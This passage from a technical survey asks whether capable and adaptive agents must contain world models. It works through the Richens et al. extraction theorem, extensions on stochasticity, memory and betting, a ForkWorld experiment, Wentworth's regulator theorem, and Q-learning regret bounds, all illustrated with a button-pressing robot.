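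A suboptimal robot may switch at the wrong threshold, but only where the two alternatives are close enough that the mistake stays within δ. With ten attempts on a normal day, a deterministic robot with δ = 0.5 must still bet on "more than eight" when k is 8. It could wait until k = 10 to switch, which would give an estimate of 0.95.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening press uses one, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Definition 5 covers every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only this family of bets, one for each threshold. An agent could perform very badly on most other goals and still reveal its environment through these bets.

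The extraction needs goals with several steps, so it fails for myopic agents, whose goals all succeed or fail at the next step. If a myopic robot in cell 3 has the goal of being in cell 4 next and presses "right", its choice shows that "right" is at least as likely to work as "left". But both buttons might work 10% of the time, or both 90%. Even a perfect myopic policy is compatible with any value between 0 and 1 for a given transition probability, so no procedure can extract a useful estimate from it.

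### A test of the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent learned a model of the environment by taking random actions, then used the model to plan. They varied this training from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents at each length. Their extraction algorithm was simpler than the one in the proof. The agent was given goals that let it choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, and the algorithm based its estimate on the run lengths at which the agent switched from one to the other. The algorithm had access to the agents' choices but not to their learned models.

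| Length of random walk | Mean error, depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduced the error much more when the agent had more experience. For agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 barely reduced the error, presumably because the agents' own models were poor and deeper goals could only measure those models more precisely. With 100 combinations of state and action, a 500-step walk gives an average of only five tries at each.

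At every walk length and goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. They therefore did not meet the premise of Theorem 1 for any δ below 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked because their average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for real agents, which are unlikely to be good at every goal. But Richens and colleagues built these agents around an explicit model, so the experiment shows that an investigator can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents without an explicit model have an implicit one.

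The agents also did all their exploring before they were tested. The model-learning and planning code contained no information about this environment, so all of it came from the random walk. If the same code had been tested before the walk, its first moves would have been unrelated to the environment's true probabilities.

### A bet before any evidence

For example, a robot might not know whether today's wires are crossed when it faces the bet with ten attempts and a threshold of five. If it always opens with "right", it commits itself to "at most five".

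| Opening | Crossed wires (p = 0.1) | Normal day (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet "at most five" | Succeeds with probability 0.9999 | Succeeds with probability 0.0016 |
| Always bet "more than five" | Succeeds with probability 0.0001 | Succeeds with probability 0.9984 |
| Toss a coin | Succeeds with probability 0.5 | Succeeds with probability 0.5 |

On a normal day, the robot that bets "at most five" has a failure rate of about 0.998. After three or four attempts it will probably have worked out what kind of day it is, but by then it can't change its bet. The policy can use histories, but that doesn't help because the history at time 0 contains only the starting state. The robot's opening press for each goal is therefore the same on both kinds of day. The extraction algorithm uses only these opening presses, so it would return the same estimate on both, and that estimate can't be close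 to both 0.1 and 0.9.

Theorem 1 allows any δ below 1, including an ignorant robot's failure rate of 0.998, but no fixed δ covers the robot at every goal depth, because its failure rate gets closer to 1 as the goals get deeper. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, a wrong bet on "at most 50" succeeds with a probability below 10<sup>−23</sup>. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that know their environment imperfectly. If a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 it breaks the bound on some goal, perhaps a very deep one.

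An ignorant agent does much better by tossing a coin. Exactly one of the two bets is right, so a random choice succeeds half the time, whatever the transition probability and the threshold. Since the best achievable probability is at most 1, the coin-tosser's δ on these goals is at most ½. Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic policy, so it doesn't cover this strategy. Language-model agents usually choose their actions with some randomness, so a version of the theorem that allows for randomness is more relevant to them.

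Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves such a version, and it requires δ to be below ½. The investigator now looks at which opening the agent favours, meaning the one it chooses more than half the time. An agent that satisfies the bound has to favour the better bet whenever that bet's chance of success exceeds

½ + δ / (2(1 − δ)).

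For δ = 0.2, this is 62.5%. The figure approaches 100% as δ approaches ½, so the agent has to reveal something on fewer and fewer bets, and the bound on the error grows without limit. At δ = ½ the agent can toss a coin every time. Cifuentes points out that the limit is ½ because every test in the proof has two alternatives. A blind guess among five alternatives would succeed only a fifth of the time, so a theorem built on such goals might hold for a larger δ. The agent would still have to do better than guessing on its first move.

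### Knowing the odds without being able to navigate

The bets require very little skill after the first step. To make ten attempts, the robot has to keep returning to cell 3 and pressing "right", and the goals have no time limit. If it presses buttons at random, it will eventually complete all ten with probability 1, and it will be as likely to win its bet as a robot that takes the shortest route. Cifuentes therefore observes that the core goals of the proof don't require the agent to move intelligently, and that it only has to reason at the first step. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make his result for partially observable environments false.

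This makes the premise an odd fit for agents that learn at test time, because the diagnostic goals measure what an agent knows before it acts, not how quickly it learns. A robot that can work out the wiring within three presses, and then goes straight to its charger every day, fails half the tests if it chooses its opening move by tossing a coin, whereas a robot that stumbles around the track but knows the odds in advance passes them all.

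Because random movement is good enough, Cifuentes can extend the theorem to agents that see only part of their state, or none of it. This extension doesn't cover the robot with unknown wiring, even if the wiring counts as a hidden part of the state. The theorem still requires that the agent be able to reach every state from every other, and no sequence of presses changes the wiring from normal to crossed.

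Suppose instead that the wires cross and uncross at random during the day. The theorem then applies, with goals about presses made "in cell 3 while the wires are crossed". A robot that satisfies the bound must know how often "right" works under each kind of wiring, and how often the wiring changes. It can place these bets without knowing the current wiring, because each bet specifies the wiring. It also does not have to notice when an attempt has counted. Cifuentes remarks that when goals refer to the true state, an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result could fail, because an agent whose observations are always the same would need no model to be optimal.

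### Restarting the clock

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their premise describes an agent that has to succeed without practice. They suggest that animals may have to do this when a failed attempt could kill them. Where nobody can model the environment in advance, they expect agents to need some online learning, at a pace limited by how fast the agents can interact with the environment. The theorem can still apply to such an agent if the test begins after the agent has learned.

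Let h be a history in which the agent has gathered evidence, and let s<sub>h</sub> be the state in which h ends. The adapted agent is the policy

π<sub>h</sub>(a | h′; ψ) = π(a | h followed by h′; ψ),

where h′ is whatever happens after the restart. The transition probabilities are constant and depend only on the current state and action, so the environment from s<sub>h</sub> onwards is the same process as before, with a different starting state. If π<sub>h</sub> satisfies the bound from s<sub>h</sub>, then it meets every condition of Theorem 1, and its opening moves determine the transition probabilities to within the same error. This follows directly from the definitions, although Richens and colleagues do not discuss it.

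The investigator carries out the extraction by holding h fixed and varying the goal. With a language-model agent, this means saving the context, starting many copies from it, and giving each a different goal. The investigator records each copy's first action and then discards the copy, so that no outcome from one test becomes evidence in the next. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search over k reduces the number of queries, to about seven for each transition if N is 100. If the agent chooses randomly, the investigator would need to repeat queries to find out which first action it favours. The procedure doesn't require access to the weights.

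Suppose the robot's history shows that it pressed "right" 20 times in cell 3, and 18 of those presses took it to cell 4. If the robot makes good use of this record, it opens with "left" at every threshold up to eight and switches at nine, so the investigator recovers 0.85. If the record instead comes from a crossed day and shows two successes in 20, the investigator recovers 0.05. The robot's weights are the same in both cases, so the difference in estimates must come from the context. But the weights still have to turn the record into the right opening at each threshold. Theorem 1 applies only to the weights and context together, and doesn't determine how the information is divided between them.

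Good performance from time 0 doesn't guarantee the bound after h, which has to be assumed separately. Definition 5 doesn't constrain how an agent behaves after a history that it would never have produced while pursuing the goal. A robot that goes straight to its charger when told to may behave strangely if it has spent the morning pacing between cells 1 and 2 before being told. Cifuentes's definition is a little stronger, because it requires good performance from every starting state. This covers whatever state h ends in, but not the effect of h on the agent itself. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a restart needs, because one of its conditions on memory has to hold after every history that the agent could reach.

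Evidence can also mislead. On 2.8% of normal days, at least two of the robot's first three presses go the wrong way. A robot that trusts those presses will bet as if the wires were crossed, and the extraction will return a probability close to 0.1 when the true value is 0.9. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem that fits this case, in which the algorithm returns the agent's own model of the environment, accurate or not, if the agent performs well according to that model. So when an investigator queries an adapted agent, the algorithm returns the environment's true transition function only if h was informative enough. Otherwise, it returns at best what the agent mistakenly concluded from h.

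Even a perfectly extracted world model would fall short of a causal one. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, because transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. A robot with a perfect transition function could plan under normal conditions but might not know whether to rely on its warning lamp after someone had reversed it.

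### What changes when the agent can explore first

A few presses before the bet greatly reduce δ for a robot that knows there are only two kinds of day. With no evidence, its best strategy is to toss a coin, which gives a δ of about 0.5 for the bet with a threshold of five. If it presses "right" once in cell 3 before betting and trusts the result, δ falls to 0.10. If it goes with the majority result of three presses, δ is 0.028, and with five presses it is 0.009. These figures average over everything the robot might see while exploring.

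An agent that starts out knowing nothing about the odds can also succeed, but it takes longer. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 exploratory presses of "right" in cell 3 and divides them into 100 blocks of ten. For any threshold k, it counts how many blocks contained at most k successes and bets with the majority. This is the voting learner from the causal-model setting applied to a different question, so the same limit holds: its probability of success is never more than 0.061 below the best achievable. Since the better bet always succeeds at least half the time, δ is at most about 0.12 for every threshold and every transition probability.

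The theorem's goals can express this more lenient test. If the robot has two extra switches, "low" and "high", the opening sub-goal can be replaced with "eventually flip a switch, and let the first one you flip be 'low'" for one alternative, and the same with "high" for the other. The robot can then explore for as long as it needs before flipping either switch. If the bound applied only to delayed bets like these, Theorem 1's conclusion would be false for the learner. The voting rule satisfies the bound in every environment, so, as in the causal-model setting, it can't contain a model of any one of them. The theorem still holds because Definition 5 also includes immediate bets.

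What the adapted agent has to know then depends on when it receives its goal. If the robot explores first and learns its goal afterwards, it has to be ready, after a single history, for every bet about every button in every cell. If it satisfies the bound on all the bets, an investigator who queries it after that history can recover the whole transition function. If the robot hears its goal first, it can collect evidence about only the one transition that matters. It might do well at every goal this way, with a different history each time, and never hold a model of the whole track. An investigator who froze it after 1,000 presses of "right" in cell 3, and then asked about "left" in cell 2, would find that it was guessing. Many language-model agents are in this second situation, since they usually receive a task before they start to explore.

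For an agent with such patchy knowledge, a guarantee for individual transitions is more useful than one for the whole environment. Lu and colleagues prove such a guarantee. If the agent's failure rate is below ½ on a set of goals that isolates one transition, then its choices determine that transition's probability with an error of order 1/n plus a term of order δ, however badly it performs elsewhere. At a depth of 100, their error bound is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for Theorem 1. Part of the improvement comes from comparing against Theorem 1's general bound, since Richens and colleagues also derive an error of order 1/n for near-optimal agents.

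Lu and colleagues tested their method on agents that had learned from 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The error fell as the goals got deeper for transitions that passed their filter, but stayed high for the others. The filter itself produces some of this difference, because it keeps a transition only if its true probability is consistent with the agent's choices. They also placed objects in a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the filter, the agent collected the key and unlocked the door by nearly the shortest route. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed it, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

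The filter requires the transition's true probability or a good independent estimate of it. An investigator can get this from a simulator or from logs of earlier interactions, but if the agent has just entered an unfamiliar environment, the only log may be its own history. The agent's choices and the investigator's check would then depend on the same evidence, and if that evidence were misleading, the filter could pass a transition that the agent had got wrong.

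## What must memory contain when the agent has to work out which environment it is in?

To bring a learning agent back within the many-goals theorem, we could treat whatever it doesn't know about its environment as a hidden part of the state. The robot's state would then be its cell together with the day's wiring, giving ten states instead of five. Chance sets the wiring each morning, and the robot sees only its cell. A normal day and a crossed day become two regions of one larger environment, where the robot's rule for turning histories into presses is a single fixed policy.

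### Why the larger environment breaks the theorem

The larger environment violates two assumptions that Richens and colleagues make, because the robot can neither see the wiring nor change it.

The bets in the proof require repeated attempts, which may be impossible now that the wiring cannot change. Suppose the goal is to make ten attempts in cell 3 while the wires are crossed. On a normal day no policy can achieve this, so the best achievable probability is zero. Every policy then satisfies the bound, whatever the robot presses first.

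Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points to a separate problem caused by the hidden wiring. When an agent sees only part of the state, its chance of winning a bet is an average over the hidden states that fit what it has seen, so its choices no longer isolate a single transition probability.

Suppose the robot knows that half of all days are crossed, and that each press moves it in the direction set by the wiring 90% of the time. A second robot always has normal wiring, but its motor is so poor that a press works only half the time. Both bet optimally on ten attempts. For the first robot, the chance of at most four successes is 49.9% and the chance of at most five is 50.1%. For the second, the chances are 37.7% and 62.3%. Both robots therefore switch at a threshold of five, and the extraction algorithm returns 0.45 for both. That is a fair estimate for the second robot but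 not for the first, because "right" works 90% of the time on normal days and 10% of the time on crossed days.

### What a fork forces into memory

The robot makes these bets before it has anything to remember, so they can't show what it must store once evidence arrives. Yamin and colleagues study the memory directly. In their framework, the agent enters a domain σ that stays fixed for the whole episode. It knows its goal and sees everything about the state except the domain. After a history h<sub>t</sub>, its memory is M<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t</sub>), and it chooses its action from the memory and the goal alone. Two histories that leave the same memory therefore lead to the same behaviour. The function f could be a neural network's rule for updating its internal state, or a scaffold's rule for trimming a transcript.

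Some differences between domains are not worth remembering. Two domains are control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. If the robot's only goals are to reach particular cells, a day when its motor works 90% of the time is control-equivalent to a day when it works 80% of the time, because the best button is the same. Even when two domains are not control-equivalent, one action may do well in both. If the robot had a third button that always moved it towards the charger, it could press that button every day without remembering the wiring.

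Theorem 1 of Yamin and colleagues therefore applies to pairs of domains that share a bottleneck, a state s† that meets two conditions. First, in each domain, every near-optimal policy reaches s† at a certain time t with probability at least ρ. Second, no action at s† is good in both domains, and in each domain every good action is better than every other action by at least ε<sub>gap</sub>.

Suppose that a single policy has regret of at most ε<sub>opt</sub> for every goal in every domain. A bad action at the bottleneck costs at least ε<sub>gap</sub>. The agent gets there with probability at least ρ, and a discount factor γ shrinks costs that come later. The agent can therefore choose badly at the bottleneck with probability at most

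η = ε<sub>opt</sub> / (ρ γ<sup>t</sup> ε<sub>gap</sub>).

Its actions at s† must then differ between the two domains, σ and σ̃. The goal and the visible state are the same in both, so only the memory can produce the difference. By the theorem, the total variation distance between the memory's probability distributions in the two domains is at least 1 − η<sub>σ</sub> − η<sub>σ̃</sub>. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

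For example, suppose every near-optimal policy passes through the bottleneck, a bad choice there adds 0.5 to regret, and discounting is negligible. An agent with regret of at most 0.05 chooses badly at most 10% of the time in each domain, so the distance is at least 0.8. If the two domains were equally likely, someone reading the agent's memory at the bottleneck could identify the correct domain 90% of the time.

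This result implies that the information is in the adapted agent, because f and the rule for choosing actions are the same in every domain and only the history differs. The result requires very little information, and one bit meaning "reverse the buttons" would be enough for the robot. An agent that keeps its whole transcript in context satisfies the requirement as soon as the transcript contains the evidence, so the theorem mainly constrains systems that compress or discard what they have seen.

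### When memory supports a transition model

In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues add an assumption and prove that transition probabilities can be approximately recovered from memory. They use probe goals, which reward the agent for what happens at the next step. For example, a probe might give the robot 1 point if it is in cell 4 after its next press, so the value of pressing "right" in cell 3 is the probability that the press works. Memory is value-sufficient if some fixed function can calculate from it the value of every action for every probe to within ε<sub>val</sub>. When memory is value-sufficient, the theorem guarantees a decoder that takes the memory and an action and returns the probabilities of the next states with an error of at most 2(ε<sub>val</sub> + ε<sub>span</sub>), where ε<sub>span</sub> measures how well the probes cover the distinctions of interest. A planner could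 use the decoder's output if small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in planning.

The assumption already contains most of this conclusion, since correct values for all the probes amount to correct transition probabilities. Low regret on ordinary goals does not imply value-sufficiency, so the second theorem doesn't follow from the first.

The decoder in the proof also contains a lot of information that isn't in the agent's memory. For each memory state, it picks a domain in which that memory can arise and returns that domain's true transition probabilities. If the robot's memory is one bit, the decoder holds the complete tables for normal and crossed wiring, and the bit selects between them. By contrast, the extraction algorithm of Richens and colleagues is the same for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions, so whatever it recovers must come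 from the agent's policy. The decoder's existence shows that memory identifies the domain well enough for someone who already knows each domain's transition probabilities.

Value-sufficiency has to hold after every possible history, including the one in which the robot has not pressed anything yet. At that point its memory is the same on both kinds of day, so any estimate of how often "right" works is wrong by at least 0.4 on one of them. The guarantee is therefore weak for any agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in, unless the guarantee covers only histories with enough evidence.

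### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues tested their ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid that resembles the robot's track with a fork at the end. The agent walks three steps along a corridor to the fork, where one arm leads up and the other down. The goal specifies which end to reach. In half of the episodes the "up" and "down" buttons are swapped, and the agent can't tell from the corridor whether they are. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the correct end and nothing for reaching the wrong one, and it loses 0.01 points for every step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

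The experiment used six neural-network agents, each trained for 5,000 episodes, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. One agent received only its current position and goal. Another also received its last three positions and the actions between them. Two were recurrent networks, which carry an internal summary from step to step. The remaining two received the domain label, one with memory and one without.

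To find out what the memories contained, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each network's internal activity at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the next position from that activity and the chosen action. They compared the decoder's error with the error from always predicting the most common next position.

| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified, first visit | Domain identified, later visits | Decoder error (baseline) |
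|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Last three positions, with actions | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, positions only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, given the label | 1.00 | – | – | 0.00 (0.50) |
| Recurrent, given the label | 0.78 | – | – | 0.00 (0.52) |

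The clearest results come from the classifier, which did no better than chance on the first visit to the fork, when no agent had any evidence about the buttons. Once an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier could identify the domain almost perfectly from the agent's internal activity.

The success rates are harder to interpret. An agent that always commits to one arm succeeds half the time, so the memoryless agent's 0.19 reflects a training failure as well as a lack of information. Yamin and colleagues attribute the training failure to contradictory training signals at the fork, which left the agent dithering until time ran out. The recurrent agent that received the label also scored only 0.78, even though the decoder could predict its moves at the fork without error. Not knowing the domain can't explain its failures, so difficulty identifying the domain may explain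 little about the other recurrent agents' similar scores. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the differences between the agents with memory are too small to rank them.

The decoder's errors partly reflect how often each agent returned to the fork. An agent that guesses an arm and turns back if it is wrong visits the fork once in half of its episodes and twice in the rest, so two-thirds of its visits are first visits. Nobody can predict where "up" leads on a first visit, so even a perfect decoder would be wrong on half of those visits, or one-third of all visits. The agent that saw its last three positions had an error of 0.33, which matches this calculation. The recurrent agents had lower errors, but not necessarily better models. An agent that wandered back and forth would make many later visits to the fork, when its moves are easy to predict.

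### Betting on the basis of the same evidence

ForkWorld tests whether memory separates two particular domains. Nayebi proves a more general result, in which the agent bets on what will happen next. A test consists of a sequence of actions α and a set W of possible observations. For example, α might be "press 'right' in cell 3" and W "land in cell 4". The agent bets for or against W, and the actions in α then take place regardless of the bet. The agent succeeds if its bet was right.

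Let p be the probability of W given the agent's history. The best bet succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p). Nayebi measures regret against this bet, which uses only the evidence the agent has seen, instead of against the informed optimum. A robot with no evidence about its wiring has p = 0.5 and zero regret whichever way it bets. The theorem can therefore apply to an agent that starts out ignorant, whereas the many-goals theorem can't because of the bet on the agent's first action.

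If m = |p − ½| is the distance from even odds, and w is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, its regret is

w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

A wrong choice adds little regret when the odds are nearly even and a lot when they are lopsided. A low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about lopsided bets. Suppose its average regret is 0.02, and half of its bets have odds of at least 75 to 25. On those bets it can choose wrongly at most 6% of the time. The premise limits only the average regret over histories and tests, so the agent may do badly on some of them. Its policy may also be random.

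To keep regret low, the robot's memory must distinguish some histories that end in the same place. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3, presses "right" and then "left", and ends up back in cell 3. In one history it moved right and then left, and in the other it moved left and then right. If the two kinds of day are equally common, "right" will work next time with probability 0.89 after the first history and 0.11 after the second. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, so its average regret over the two is at least 0.44. Nayebi proves a general lower bound on regret, proportional to how often the memory fails to distinguish histories that warrant opposite, confident bets.

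It follows directly that memory must track changes in what Nayebi calls the regime, a hidden condition that reverses the best bet. He compares variables that track the regime with moods, which influence many kinds of behaviour at once. The result requires less than this comparison suggests, since a line in a notes file that reads "wires crossed" would satisfy it.

Bets at even odds can't reveal how confident the agent is. A robot that gives "right" a 60% chance places the same bet as one that gives it a 90% chance, and Nayebi shows that even perfect choices on all such bets can leave the probabilities undetermined. An investigator can recover them by having the agent choose between betting on W and entering a lottery that pays out with a known probability λ, and repeating the choice for K evenly spaced values of λ. The average squared error of the recovered probabilities is then at most twice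 the agent's average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the root-mean-square error is no more than about 0.11.

These probabilities depend on what has happened so far. For the robot that knows half of all days are crossed, the chance that "right" will work is 0.5 before any presses and 0.18 after one press has gone the wrong way. The extraction algorithm's earlier estimate of 0.45 was reasonably close to the 0.5, even though it was wrong about every individual day. To produce the right probability after each history, the system needs the record of what happened and some knowledge of how common crossed wires are and what they do. Like the many-goals theorem, this one doesn't determine how that knowledge is divided between the memory and the fixed rule that reads it.

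### When the task arrives after the data

How detailed the memory must be depends on what the agent might have to use it for. The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth made this precise in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, his repair of Conant and Ashby's theorem. He notes that the original theorem assumes the regulator observes the system's state directly, which is why even a trivial device can satisfy it.

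In Wentworth's repaired version, information arrives in two stages. The regulator first receives data X about a system S and stores a summary M. It then receives Y, which in effect determines the game it must play, and it must act on M and Y without looking at X again. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally given its information and that M contains no more information than it needs. He also assumes that the set of possible games is rich enough that, whenever two data sets would justify different beliefs about S, at least one game has a different best strategy under each.

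Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior P(S | X), the probability of each possible state of the system given the data. If two data sets lead to the same posterior, the same strategy is best for both, so a minimal summary does not distinguish them. If they lead to different posteriors, some game requires a different strategy for each, so the summary must distinguish them.

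For example, suppose the robot watches a technician press its buttons in the morning and receives a task in the afternoon. If the task is always to reach the charger, one bit is enough, because the robot only needs to know which wiring is more likely. Now suppose the robot might instead have to choose between a bet that the wires are crossed and a lottery that pays out 95% of the time. One press that goes the wrong way makes crossed wires 90% likely, and two make them 99% likely. The robot should choose the lottery after one such press and the bet after two, so its memory has to distinguish the two cases. If the lottery could have any chance of paying out, the memory would have to preserve the exact probability that the wires are crossed.

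A language-model agent must keep different posteriors apart if it is optimal and faces enough possible tasks. The claim that its memory contains only the posterior depends on pressure to store less. A complete transcript isn't minimal, because it also records the order of the presses, which doesn't affect the posterior here. The scaffold's limited space for notes creates some pressure towards a shorter summary, but nothing guarantees that a real scaffold produces the shortest one. Most language-model agents also know their task in advance, so they needn't keep the whole posterior.

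Wentworth's result also helps show where the world model is stored. A learner that assumes more about its environments needs to keep less in memory. If S is just the wiring, the posterior is a single probability, and the knowledge of what each kind of wiring does must be in the fixed rule that uses the posterior. If S is the whole table of transition probabilities, the posterior is a world model with a degree of confidence attached to each possible table, and all of it is in memory.

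### The cost of finding out

Wentworth's regulator receives its data without having to act. In ForkWorld, the agent has to enter an arm to learn how the buttons work, which is a problem for the first theorem of Yamin and colleagues. The theorem measures regret against the informed optimum, which doesn't need to gather evidence. But memory can differ between domains at the bottleneck only if the histories already differ. The theorem's premise can therefore hold only if the agent can get its evidence before the bottleneck while adding almost no regret.

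In ForkWorld, no agent without the domain label satisfies the theorem's premise. The bottleneck must be a state that every near-optimal policy reaches at a particular time, including the policy that already knows the domain. That policy passes the fork once, after three steps, so the theorem can apply only to the first visit. On a first visit, the memories are the same in both domains, which is consistent with the classifier's score of 0.48.

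An uninformed agent can't meet the theorem's regret requirement in ForkWorld. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yamin and colleagues used, an agent that enters the wrong arm and comes back loses about 0.038. An uninformed agent can do no better than toss a coin at the fork, so its regret is at least 0.019 in one of the domains. The theorem requires regret below ½ργ<sup>T</sup>ε<sub>gap</sub>, where T is an upper limit on the time taken to reach the bottleneck, and in ForkWorld this threshold is at most 0.0095. It is so low because the agent can press "stay" at the fork and lose only about 0.02, which limits ε<sub>gap</sub>. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the high scores on later visits, though they are good evidence that trained networks retain what they need.

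The theorem does apply when the agent gets the evidence without taking extra actions. Suppose a lamp in the corridor showed whether the buttons were swapped, and the agent couldn't see the lamp from the fork. An agent could then match the informed optimum, but only if it remembered at the fork what the lamp had shown. A coding agent is in a similar position if it reads a version number in a file it had to open anyway, and that number determines which command it should use twenty steps later.

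At the other extreme, a mistake might be irreversible. Suppose the first cell of the wrong arm is a trap that ends the episode with no reward. An agent without the label must choose at the fork with no evidence, and the correct arm in one domain contains the trap in the other. If the domains are equally likely, no such agent can succeed more than 50% of the time. The table gives the average regret of the best agent without the label, ignoring discounting.

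| Version of ForkWorld | Best success rate without the label | Average regret per episode | Does the best agent need memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0.01 | Yes |
| Wrong arm ends the episode | 50% | 0.49 | No |
| Wrong arm ends the episode, but the domain and the agent's memory last for 50 episodes | 99% | 0.01 | Yes |

In the version with the trap, an agent that always presses "up" when its goal is up remembers nothing, yet does as well as any uninformed agent can. The domains differ as much as before, and an optimal agent that knows the domain still succeeds every time. Knowing the domain would help more than in the original version, but the uninformed agent has no way to learn it in time. The theorem's conclusion is false for this agent, but so is its premise, so the agent is not a counterexample.

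The last row shows that this depends on how long the memory lasts. If the agent's notes survive the end of an episode and the buttons stay the same, it can learn from a failure in the first episode what to do in the next 49. The same trap then does no more harm per episode than a wrong turn in the original ForkWorld. A coding agent is in this position if it can restart from a clean copy of a repository without losing its notes, but an agent that sends a customer's money to the wrong account can't go back to the state before the transfer.

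Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives an even simpler example with a safe and a risky action. The safe action earns ½ in both of two environments, and the risky action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. A learner that has seen only demonstrations of the safe action can't tell the environments apart, so its worst-case regret is at least ¼. A single trial of the risky action identifies the environment and makes zero regret possible, but Yu doesn't include the trial itself in the regret. If the trial is the first of N decisions that count, it adds ½ to total regret in the environment where the risky action earns 0, so average regret there is 1/(2N). This is negligible for a thousand decisions, but for a single decision it is ½, which is worse than guessing.

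Nayebi's definition of regret neither penalizes ignorance nor rewards an agent for overcoming it. A robot that never pressed a button would always face even odds on its wiring, so it could have zero regret on those bets with no memory at all. His theorems exclude this case by requiring a certain share of the tests to have confident answers, in both directions. The evaluation's designer has to ensure that the histories contain enough evidence for such answers, because an agent can have low regret on the bets without looking for evidence.

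## Can an agent adapt well without building a model?

A robot that only ever has to reach one charger can follow a list of which button to press in each cell. Reinforcement learning and control theory both have proofs that a learner can acquire such a rule from experience, in any environment of a broad class, without working out where each action leads. The reinforcement-learning proofs are especially strong because they measure regret against the best policy for an agent that already knows the environment, and they count every mistake the learner makes while exploring.

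### Learning values instead of transitions

A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. A model-free learner adjusts a policy or a table of values without estimating those probabilities. In Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, the table entry Q<sub>h</sub>(s, a) estimates the total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on.

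Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved that a version of Q-learning comes close to the best regret that any method can guarantee. Their setting has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may differ from one step to the next. Every entry starts at H, the most that an episode can pay. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

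1. In state s, take the action a with the highest entry.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′, and add one to t, the number of times it has tried a in s at this step of the episode.
3. Replace Q<sub>h</sub>(s, a) with (1 − α<sub>t</sub>) Q<sub>h</sub>(s, a) + α<sub>t</sub> [r + V<sub>h+1</sub>(s′) + b<sub>t</sub>].

Here V<sub>h+1</sub>(s′) is the highest entry for s′ at the next step, capped at H. The learning rate α<sub>t</sub> is (H + 1)/(H + t), and b<sub>t</sub> is a bonus that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The high starting values and the bonus raise the entries for untried actions, so the agent keeps trying them until the evidence lowers those entries. Without this optimism, Q-learning can be extremely slow. Suppose a reward requires 20 correct presses in a row on a two-button panel, and one wrong press forfeits the reward for that episode. An agent that starts with all entries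 at zero and explores by pressing at random would need about a million episodes to get its first reward.

The algorithm uses the next state s′ once, to look up its value, and then discards it. It keeps only a table of SAH values and some counts, whereas the model-based algorithms that Jin and colleagues compare it with store S²AH transition probabilities. With 1,000 states (S), 10 actions (A) and 20 steps (H), that is 200,000 values compared with 200 million probabilities. The difference is smaller if the probabilities are the same at every step, or if each action has only a few possible outcomes.

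Over T steps, total regret is at most of order √(H⁴SAT), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Average regret per episode therefore falls towards zero, and the bound on it halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples. A more elaborate bonus improves the bound on total regret to √(H³SAT) when T is large. No algorithm, with or without a model, can guarantee better than order √(H²SAT), so a model could improve the worst-case guarantee by at most a factor of about √H.

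These bounds are loose for small problems. If the robot's track has five cells and its episodes last ten steps, the simpler bound on its average regret after E episodes is about 1,000/√E points, ignoring constants and logarithms. The robot can score at most ten points per episode, so the bound is uninformative until it has completed 10,000 episodes.

A bound on total regret also provides a good frozen agent. If average regret is low, a policy picked at random from those the learner used is probably close to optimal. That policy is a list of actions, one for each state and step, and it needs no further learning. *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to tasks that never end, in which later rewards count for less.

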